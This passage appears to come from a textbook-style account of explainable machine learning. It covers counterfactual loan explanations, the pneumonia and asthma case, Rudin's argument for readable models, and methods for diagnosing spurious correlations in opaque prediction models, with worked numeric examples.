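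| Regulator | Does the model disadvantage a protected group, and did the bank give the true reason at the time? | A global account of the model and its training data, plus stored decisions and explanations. | Run pairs of applications that differ in one respect. Replay old decisions and compare the explanations with the stored ones. |

The loan officer's check is difficult because the bank knows whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but never learns whether those it refused would have. Its past cases therefore provide little evidence about wrongful refusals. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an explanation produced for a regulator's audit should be identical to the one the bank gave at the time of the decision, so the bank has to keep either the explanations or the exact version of the model.

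The applicant's row is the easiest to turn into a contract term. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes such counterfactual explanations as contrastive, because they name the changes to an input that would have produced another outcome. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) connects them with the questions "why not?" and "how to be that?" The bank could require the system to name, for every refusal, at most two changes that the applicant can make and that would lead the same version of the model to approve her. A tester can rerun 500 refusals a month with those changes and count each failure as a defect.

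Suppose an applicant owes £4,500 on cards with a combined limit of £10,000, or 45% of her limit. According to the explanation, the model would have approved her at 30%. The tester lowers the debt to £3,000, runs the model again and gets an approval, so the explanation passes. But the applicant can also reach 30% without repaying anything, by asking her card companies to raise the limit to £15,000. Lipton describes this manoeuvre in real credit scoring and notes that it leaves a person's ability to repay unchanged. The explanation was faithful and useful to the applicant, and it also revealed to the bank that one of the model's inputs is easy to manipulate. Giving applicants vaguer reasons would only hide that weakness, whereas an engineer could replace the input with one that tracks what people owe.

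## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

Once the bank has written down what it needs explained, it can buy a readable model or an opaque one with post hoc explanations added. People usually choose the opaque model because they assume that a model simple enough to read must be less accurate. The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project whose researchers decided not to use their most accurate model on patients.

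### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several American institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the best predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

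The researchers also tried a method that learns short rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the team showed this rule to doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and come in sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the care that had made their risk low.

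The neural network had learned from the same patients, so the team assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed that by, for example, retraining the network without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But they held the network back because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

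Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the rule learner had missed. Caruana believes the neural network had learned about chest pain too. Nobody checked, but his guess is reasonable because the pattern was in the network's training data.

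### Reading and editing an additive model

The newer model was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It calculates the probability of death, p, from the patient's inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum is like the weighted sum in the X-ray example, but each input has a curve f instead of a single weight. Risk can therefore stay flat until age 50 and then climb, which isn't possible with a single weight for age. The second sum covers pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from their separate effects, such as age and cancer. People can view each curve as a line graph and each pair as a heat map.

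The computer first fits a curve for each input, building it from many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of inputs that help explain the remaining errors, and keeps the number of pairs that works best in cross-validation, which tests the model on data held back from training. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and 1,035 possible pairs. The final model included ten of those pairs, so a doctor would have to look at 56 graphs to read the whole model.

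The graphs show contributions to the logarithm of the odds. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma contributes −0.4 and a patient's other terms cancel out. Her total is −2.6, a risk of 6.9%, and a hospital that admits everyone above 8% would send her home. A doctor who sees the asthma graph dip below zero can flatten it to zero, which returns her risk to 10%, or redraw it at +0.4, which raises her risk to 14%. Either change would get her admitted. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions overall.

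The doctor has to choose the +0.4 by judgement, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without fast treatment. Scoring the model on test patients can't confirm her choice either. They received the same care as the training patients, so the edited model will probably score slightly worse on them although it is safer to use. Deleting the asthma column before training would be a poor substitute, because other inputs that go with asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect. Caruana recommends keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the finished model.

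The graphs also exposed a problem with the heart rate data. The curve had an odd shape, and when Caruana and colleagues looked into it, they found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero. If a hospital had entered a real heart rate of 80, its contribution to the model's prediction would not have been based on any data.

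Caruana and colleagues warn that even readable graphs shouldn't be interpreted causally. Predicted risk jumps at age 67, which may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and again at 86, which may be an accident of the fitting. Caruana adds that whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. An insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the pattern, because the patients with asthma did survive more often.

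### Rudin's argument against explaining afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the user can't tell whether the present case is among the other 10%.

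Rudin's example of an explanation that predicts outputs well but gives the wrong reasons concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score that uses only those two could produce the same result. (This doesn't make the score fair. It means that ProPublica's model could not show which inputs COMPAS uses.)

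Rudin's argument about faithfulness is sound, but it proves less than the title of her paper suggests. An incomplete explanation can still correctly answer the question a person asked. For example, a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal can correctly identify a change that would have led to approval, which the bank can check by rerunning the model, even if it explains little about other applicants. Rudin's case is much stronger when a readable model predicts equally well, since the bank then gains nothing by accepting an imperfect explanation.

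Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and her best-known example is a readable alternative to COMPAS. The alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If 1% of those inputs were mistyped, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The example is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complex models.

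### Why a simple model may do as well

Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect accurate readable models. It starts from the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. For a class of models F whose best member f* has loss L(f*), the set contains every model that does almost as well:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained show the same phenomenon. Rudin sees it as an opportunity to pick a readable model, though those researchers saw it as a danger.

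This only works if the Rashomon set contains readable models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), explains why it often should. If models that predict alike are close together, and every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then a Rashomon set with room for four separate balls of radius δ contains at least four simple models, one in each ball. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which this conclusion can be proved. The condition that every complex model has a simple one nearby is plausible for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones well, but it needs to be checked for other classes of model.

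The set of models that perform about equally well also has to be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data tend to enlarge it. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different luck, and no model can tell them apart. When outcomes depend so much on chance, a complex model easily fits accidents of the training data and then does worse on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger fraction of those perform about equally well.

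Engineers can roughly judge whether a dataset allows many about equally accurate models by trying very different algorithms on it. If the algorithms score alike, the set of such models is probably large, according to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Rudin and colleagues tried seven types of model on loan data from a FICO competition on explaining opaque models. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the most accurate was a readable additive model. A decision tree with seven end points reached about 72% and took 8.1 seconds to compute.

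Models with similar scores can still depend on different inputs. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input, an external risk estimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. If the bank picks the additive model, it can give applicants the true reasons for its decisions. But it should not claim that these reasons explain another model's decisions or what makes people default.

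### How much accuracy readable models lose

Several recent studies have directly compared the two kinds of model on tabular data, which consists of rows of named inputs such as age or income. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ten types of model on identifying people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) includes results averaged over 24 real datasets. Both use the explainable boosting machine, a common form of additive model, as a readable model for comparison. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) instead compares an opaque model with an additive model made of smooth curves.

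| Study | Task | Readable model, AUC | Best opaque model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Rudin and colleagues | Loan default | 0.806 | 0.799 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Earlier heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | Average of 24 datasets | about 0.908 | 0.909 |
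| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Prediction on tabular data | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The pneumonia row leaves out the 1990s neural network, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so it would have roughly tied with the additive model. In the heart-attack study, out of 1,000 pairs of one affected and one unaffected person, the opaque model would rank about one more correctly than the readable model. In the last row it would rank 17 more correctly, which could matter. That study also found that additive summaries of the opaque model predicted nearly as well as the model itself, and it concludes that an opaque model explained this way keeps its accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown. This is a reasonable reply to Rudin, but it concerns how well the summaries predict. Her complaint about COMPAS was that a summary can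 predict well and still give the wrong reasons.

Readable models trail opaque ones more often when predicting a quantity (regression) than when predicting a category (classification). *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, beat an additive model with no terms for pairs of inputs on 12 of 14 regression datasets but only 5 of 10 classification datasets. Letting an input's curve change with the values of other inputs closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification.

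Many of these comparisons come from people promoting a method, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that this can bias the results. Their study covers 216 datasets but compares readable methods only with one another. They found no stable ranking of these methods in classification, so a poor score from one readable method does not show that the task needs an opaque model.

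Readable models are harder to build for images and language. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and the brightness of any one of them means almost nothing by itself. A cloudy patch in a lung can appear in many places, so a fixed curve for each pixel won't capture it, and there are over 1.2 billion pairs of pixels, too many for a person to inspect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. That seems right for chairs but less so for medicine, where an X-ray may not settle the diagnosis and the pixels are just as hard to use one by one. It is unclear what Rudin's theory implies for such cases.

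### People can miss faults in readable models

People may misunderstand a model even when its form is readable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 people among four versions of the model and a control group that had no model. Each version used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. All four versions predicted the same prices for the apartments shown, so only the presentation differed.

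People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but the researchers did not find that they followed its advice more closely. The model's price was much too high for some unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw only the predictions. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

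The experiments count against the idea that showing a loan officer the scorecard will by itself help her catch its errors. They don't refute the pneumonia example, because the participants were lay people pricing one apartment after another. A doctor who reviews 56 graphs before a hospital adopts a model has a different task and more time.

Additive models can also become too complicated for an expert to review. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise graphs these models learn in practice are often too jagged for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and they examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. This is a sensible way to look at a patient, but it could miss a pattern like the asthma one elsewhere in the model.

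Clearly named inputs can carry spurious signals too. The survey data used by Bin Tareaf and colleagues recorded whether people had had a chest scan and whether a doctor had diagnosed angina or coronary heart disease. Both often result from finding heart disease, so they are little use for screening people who don't yet know they are ill. Every model scored about 0.89 with these inputs, the figure that dozens of earlier studies had reported. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, including the readable one's. The readable model's graphs showed the problem, but a reader still had to ask whether the scan came before or after the diagnosis.

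The same study shows the limits of editing. At a single threshold, the readable model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Averaged over five runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs stood in for sex. Also adjusting the baseline separately for women and men reduced it to 1.0. For the opaque XGBoost model, however, setting a separate threshold for each sex was enough to reduce the gap to 1.1 points. Readability wasn't necessary for closing the gap, but it helped the researchers see where sex entered the model, for example in combination with age and smoking.

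### Putting readable concepts inside a network

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise for images. One part of it, g, is a neural network that converts an image x into a short list of concepts chosen by experts, and a second part, h, predicts the outcome from that list alone:

c = g(x), then y = h(c)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If h is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept counts. She can also correct a concept that the network got wrong and rerun h. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of knee osteoarthritis by Koh and colleagues in which such corrections significantly improved performance.

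The main drawback is the labelling. To train g on 20,000 X-rays with ten concepts, experts have to make 200,000 judgements in addition to the diagnoses. At ten seconds each, that is about fourteen weeks of full-time work, and Lee and colleagues note that the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets. Accuracy may also suffer if the experts leave out an important concept, since h uses only the concepts on the list.

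The network g remains opaque, so it could report a narrowed joint because of a mark left by a particular scanner. A doctor is more likely to catch this than with an ordinary network, because she can check "narrowed joint" against the image. Rudin's 2018 paper describes another compromise that avoids concept labels. The network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the throat of one bird with the throat of a known sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and people may not see the likeness it finds.

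### Conditions that favour each choice

A buyer can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training both kinds on the same data and testing them in the setting where the model will be used. Rudin suggests requiring sellers of opaque models to report the accuracy of readable alternatives, which would give the buyer this comparison before it signs a contract. An opaque model is useful even if the buyer never deploys it, because its score shows what accuracy is possible.

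The case for a readable model is strongest when the inputs are named and meaningful and the outcome depends heavily on chance, as in lending. It is also strong when the training data reflect people's earlier decisions, since past treatment can hide a risk, as it did for asthma patients. But the benefit depends on whether someone who knows the field reads the model before release, with enough time to do it properly and the authority to change it. Building a readable model can also take more expertise and computing time than training an opaque one, though Rudin argues that this extra effort is small compared with the consequences of a flawed decision system.

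An opaque model is the better choice when it is substantially more accurate and its errors are easy to detect by other means. Giving up accuracy can also harm people. On the pneumonia dataset where the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, choosing the readable model meant ranking nine more pairs of patients wrongly in every hundred. The team accepted this measurable loss to avoid dangers it had no way to measure. That was defensible because the network might have sent high-risk patients home. With today's additive models, the team might have given up less accuracy.

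A concept bottleneck is worth trying first if the inputs are images and experts already record suitable concepts in their reports. Many hospitals don't have these concept labels and can't spare radiologists for months to produce them. They will probably use an ordinary network, and their engineers will have to look for its faults without being able to read how it reaches its predictions.

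## Finding the fault in an opaque prediction model

Suppose a radiologist reports that the hospital's X-ray network has classified a healthy patient as sick. An engineer can't trace the error to a faulty line of code, as she could in handwritten software, so she has to investigate mostly by observing the network from the outside. A sensible way to start is to reproduce the error and find out which other patients it affects. She can then form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by changing the input, compute which parts of the input drove the output, and trace the training examples behind the behaviour. After that, she can repair the model and test it again. The same steps apply to a risk score such as the bank's.

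### Three places where a fault can enter

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the parameters or the inputs at the time of use.

| Where the fault enters | X-ray example | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some images carry the wrong diagnosis, or a hospital tag goes with disease. | Look at cases where the suspected signal and the diagnosis disagree. |
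| Parameters | A bug in the code resets part of the network to random values. | Rerun an old test set and compare the score with the recorded one. |
| Inputs at use | A software update inverts the colours of new images. | Process the same image the old way and see whether the output changes. |

Faults in the parameters are usually the easiest to notice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) points out that these faults make predictions wrong, so engineers who monitor the loss and the usual scores will see them. A spurious signal in the training data can stay hidden because the model gives right answers for the wrong reason.

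Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, then trained a BERT model on the rest to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On test reviews with that word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were of this kind, so the failure could lower overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. An engineer who checked 20 random reviews would have about an even chance of seeing none of them.

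Engineers can also inherit a fault from data they have never seen. Many start from a network that someone else trained on unlabelled data, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such networks often rely on spurious signals too.

### Reproducing the error and finding the patients it affects

When handwritten software fails, it often stops with an error message and a list of the instructions it was running. A wrong output from the network is a number that looks like any other. To reproduce it, the engineer needs the same version of the parameters, the original image and every step that prepared the image, such as cropping and scaling. If she gets a different output, she should first check what changed between the two runs.

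The two-weight X-ray model from the worked example is useful for trying out the steps because anyone can check the results against its weights. The patient is healthy and has the hospital tag but no lesion sign. The total is 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.56 (the weights are rounded), which gives a probability of disease of 1/(1 + e^−1.56) = 0.83.

This error alone doesn't prove the model is faulty. Of the dataset's 115 patients with the tag and no lesion sign, 95 were sick, so 0.83 is the correct probability at this hospital. Any model that uses only these two clues will make at least 20 mistakes in this group. A single wrong result for a valid input shows that a handwritten program has a bug, but to find a fault in a prediction model, an engineer has to look for a pattern in the errors.

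The pattern may appear only if she groups the patients in the right way. The model makes 50 mistakes among the 1,000 patients. Its error rate is 5% for patients with the tag and 5% for those without, so grouping by tag alone doesn't reveal the pattern. Among well patients, however, it is wrong about all 25 who have the tag and none of the 475 who don't. Among sick patients, it is wrong about all 25 without the tag and none of the 475 with it.

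She can make this comparison only if somebody recorded the tag. *SpurBreast* (2025) analysed more than 100 features of patients, devices and imaging protocols for breast MRI scans, and found that the scanner's magnetic field strength and the image's orientation stood out as spurious signals. A hospital that keeps only the image and the diagnosis would not have recorded either feature.

### Testing a suspected cause

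In handwritten software, the failed instruction narrows the search to a few variables. A network's failure can have any number of causes, so engineers have to get ideas from technicians who know how the hospital makes its images, from recorded data or from patterns in heatmaps. They can also screen a dataset for one kind of shortcut at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can separate positive images from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut.

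Once the engineer suspects the tag, she can run a counterfactual test by editing the tag out of the image and running the model again. The total falls from 1.56 to −4.33 and the probability from 0.83 to 0.01, so the tag decided the answer for this patient. This is like changing one variable in a debugger and rerunning the program. The test doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so a hospital can also use it on a vendor's secret model.

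To find out whether the problem is general, she can repeat the test on many images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for this. If j is the class that goes with the signal, the score is the probability that adding the signal changes the model's answer to j:

score = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that x lacks the signal and f(x) ≠ j )

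In the worked example, the model classifies all 500 patients without the tag as healthy. Adding the tag makes it classify all 500 as sick, so the tag's score is 1. The lesion sign's score is 0, because adding it to the 385 patients with neither clue changes none of the predictions. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as reliance on the signal and required scores below 0.1 for a model to count as normal.

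The edit itself can affect the result. A grey rectangle where the tag used to be may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the rectangle rather than to the tag's absence. A good control is to cover random patches of the same size and compare the changes in the prediction. Removing one signal can also have no effect because another is enough to produce the same prediction, as with the model that flags any patient with either a chest drain or a metal token. Some signals, like the noise of a particular scanner, are spread over the whole image, so they can't be cut out.

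### Dividing an output among its inputs

A debugger shows the values of the variables that went into a failed instruction. Feature attribution is a rough substitute that gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain a suspected signal, so developers need a suspicion before they use the method. If they suspect that a model relies on a tag that appears in some X-rays, for example, they need to compute the heatmap on an X-ray with the tag, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

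In the calculations below, a clue counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The model's total is then F = 1.39 × lesion + 2.94 × tag.

**Gradients.** The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly:

gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the input varies. In the worked example, the gradients are 1.39 for the lesion sign and 2.94 for the tag, whether or not a patient has these clues. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives attributions of −1.39 for the missing lesion sign and +2.94 for the tag.

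A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it shrinks when the output levels off. The gradient of the probability with respect to the tag is 0.42 for the patient without the lesion sign, but 0.04 for a patient with both clues, whose probability is already 0.99. The tag has the same weight in both cases, but the second patient's heatmap would be much fainter.

**Integrated gradients.** This method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

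IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer calculates the gradient at perhaps 50 points along the path and averages the results. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and b, so an output that levels off no longer hides an input's contribution.

The result depends on the baseline, though. With both clues set to zero, halfway between present and absent, the attributions are again +2.94 for the tag and −1.39 for the lesion sign. If the baseline is a patient with neither clue, they become +5.89 and 0. Each pair is correct for its baseline. The second explains why this patient's result differs from that of an untagged patient who also lacked the lesion sign. Expected gradients, a later variant, averages attributions over many baselines taken from real images.

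**LIME.** This method replaces the model with a simple one that imitates it near a single input. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give copies that are closer to the original more weight.
5. Fit a weighted sum g to the model's outputs, usually with a limit on the number of patches it can use.

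The fit makes this error small, where π(z) is the weight of copy z:

Σ π(z) · ( F(z) − g(z) )²

The model in the worked example is a weighted sum, so LIME gives +2.94 and −1.39 if blanking a clue sets it to zero. For a network, LIME's results can change with the patch size, the weights given to the copies and the random sample. Its explanation also applies only to images close to the chosen one, and the blanked copies may look so odd that the model's outputs for them mean little.

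**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For an input with n features, v(S) is the average output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others vary. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every set S without i. The formula amounts to revealing the features in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when i appears. If the tag comes first, the average output moves from 0 to 2.94. If it comes second, the output moves from −1.39 to 1.56, which is the same change apart from rounding. The tag's share is therefore +2.94.

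The order in which features are added matters for the model that flags patients with a drain or a metal token. When a patient has both, whichever comes first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. This works where removing the signals one at a time would find nothing. But the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, and 20 features already have more than a million. SHAP, a common implementation, therefore approximates the values. Varying the "missing" features independently can also create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man.

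All of these methods give a location or a named input, which the engineer still has to interpret. A bright spot over the lung could mean that the network detected cloudiness there or noise from a particular scanner.

### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

For written code, the version history can show who introduced a faulty line and when. The closest equivalent for a model is to find the training examples that pushed it towards the wrong answer. An engineer could leave out one example, retrain and look at the difference, but with 20,000 images this would take 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If z is a training example, the change in the loss on the failed case after removing z is roughly

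(1/n) · ∇ℓ(failed case)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the parameters' trained values. A negative result means the model would do better on the failed case without z.

The model's loss on the healthy patient with the tag is 1.75. The 770 training patients with both clues or neither have no influence on it. The harmful examples are the 190 patients for whom the tag matched the diagnosis and the lesion sign didn't. Removing any one of them would lower the loss by about 0.004. The 40 patients for whom the lesion sign was right and the tag wrong are helpful, and removing one would raise the loss by 0.021. An engineer may realise what the harmful images have in common by looking through them, but she can't get this from the formula.

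Adding up the estimates for single examples can give a badly wrong estimate for a group. The sum of the 190 harmful influences predicts that the loss would fall by 0.83, but retraining without all 190 examples would bring the loss close to zero, because the lesion sign would be right in every remaining case where the clues disagree. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which may not be true for neural networks. For the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, H would have about 48 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

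Influence functions seem better suited to finding wrong labels, since a mislabelled image often pushes the model away from the correct label for similar images. Idahl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and used influence functions to help find the flipped labels.

### Repairing the model and testing it again

The simplest repair is to delete the images that contain the spurious signal and retrain. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that this also removes useful features. In the worked example, deleting every image with the tag would remove 475 of the 500 sick patients. (Their title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading its examiner's body language.)

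Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is to add the artefact to images of every class and continue training, so that it no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The other is to suppress it inside the network with little or no retraining. Engineers collect activations for images with and without the artefact, and train a linear classifier to find the direction v that separates them. In the simplest version, they then remove that direction from the activations a:

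a′ = a − (a · v) v

where v has length 1. Anders and colleagues report that their methods greatly reduced reliance on artefacts in models of everyday photographs, faces and skin lesions. Other researchers add a penalty during training when an attribution method highlights the artefact. That is riskier, because a network can be trained to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, so a clean heatmap doesn't prove that the repair worked.

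Medical images may contain several spurious signals at once. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to separate disease features from these signals by minimising the information they share. The paper reports that this reduced shortcut learning on three datasets of MRI scans and X-rays.

Repairs can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the fault. In a 2015 paper on the maintenance costs of machine learning, Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and wrote that "changing anything changes everything". A model combines its inputs to make a prediction, so changing one alters how much weight the others should get. If an engineer removes the hospital tag and retrains the model, it can rely instead on another signal from the same ward, just as it could use wheezing in place of asthma.

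Even a successful repair has side effects. If the engineer deletes the tag from the two-weight model, the risk rises from 1% to 20% for the 385 patients with neither clue, who had nothing to do with the original complaint. A hospital that sends home everyone below 10% would stop sending these patients home. In handwritten software, the engineer could look up which other functions use a line before changing it.

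Editing activations has a similar problem when features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network that stored five features as the corners of a pentagon. Removing one feature's direction would weaken the two neighbouring features by about 10% and the two opposite ones by about 65%. In a larger network, the engineer may not know which features overlap with the tag.

Retesting therefore has to cover much more than the failed case. She should repeat the counterfactual test on many images, recalculate the error rate for each group, and compare the old and new outputs on a fixed set of patients to see whose results changed. Programmers do something similar with regression tests, but those have a known correct output for every case. In her retest, a lower overall score may mean the fix worked, because a model that ignores the tag does worse at the original hospital but better where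 the tag appears at random.

The test data also mustn't contain the same shortcut, or the results will look too good. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a prostate biopsy study, warns that this can happen when some scanners handled more of the severe cases.

### Hip fractures, horses and COVID-19

Three well-known investigations from 2018 to 2020 found faults in prediction models in different ways. The models are old, but their errors show how much investigators can learn from each step.

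Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same images revealed the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Hospital data alone, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve this.

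Researchers found the fault without attribution, by regrouping the test patients. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with a fracture-free X-ray from a similar patient and compared the network's scores.

| How the patients were matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient data, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient data and hospital data | 0.52 |

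A team that had matched only by age and sex would have thought the network was sound. With full matching, the network did no better than guessing, so its predictions came mainly from variables other than age and sex.

The network's design may be part of the fault. The researchers reduced each image to 299 × 299 pixels and then to ten summary numbers, eight of which reflected the scanner more than any other recorded variable. A hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching. That network first zoomed in on the joint and used much sharper images, but the study also had different patients, better labels and fewer variables to match. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that zooming in may help, but they didn't test it as a fix.

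*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses. The classifier's average precision for horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network on the same photographs. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps. This method passes the output back through the model and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag that named the photograph's source and appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

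A counterfactual test confirmed the fault. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the answer changed to "horse". The neural network's answer hardly changed when they removed the tag. Its earlier training on a larger collection of photographs probably helped.

The researchers missed a different fault in the neural network when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. They found it only after a program shrank the heatmaps and grouped similar ones. For some aeroplanes, the network was using the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue because of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers didn't retrain either model to remove its fault, but Anders and colleagues later extended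 this grouping method and combined it with their repairs.

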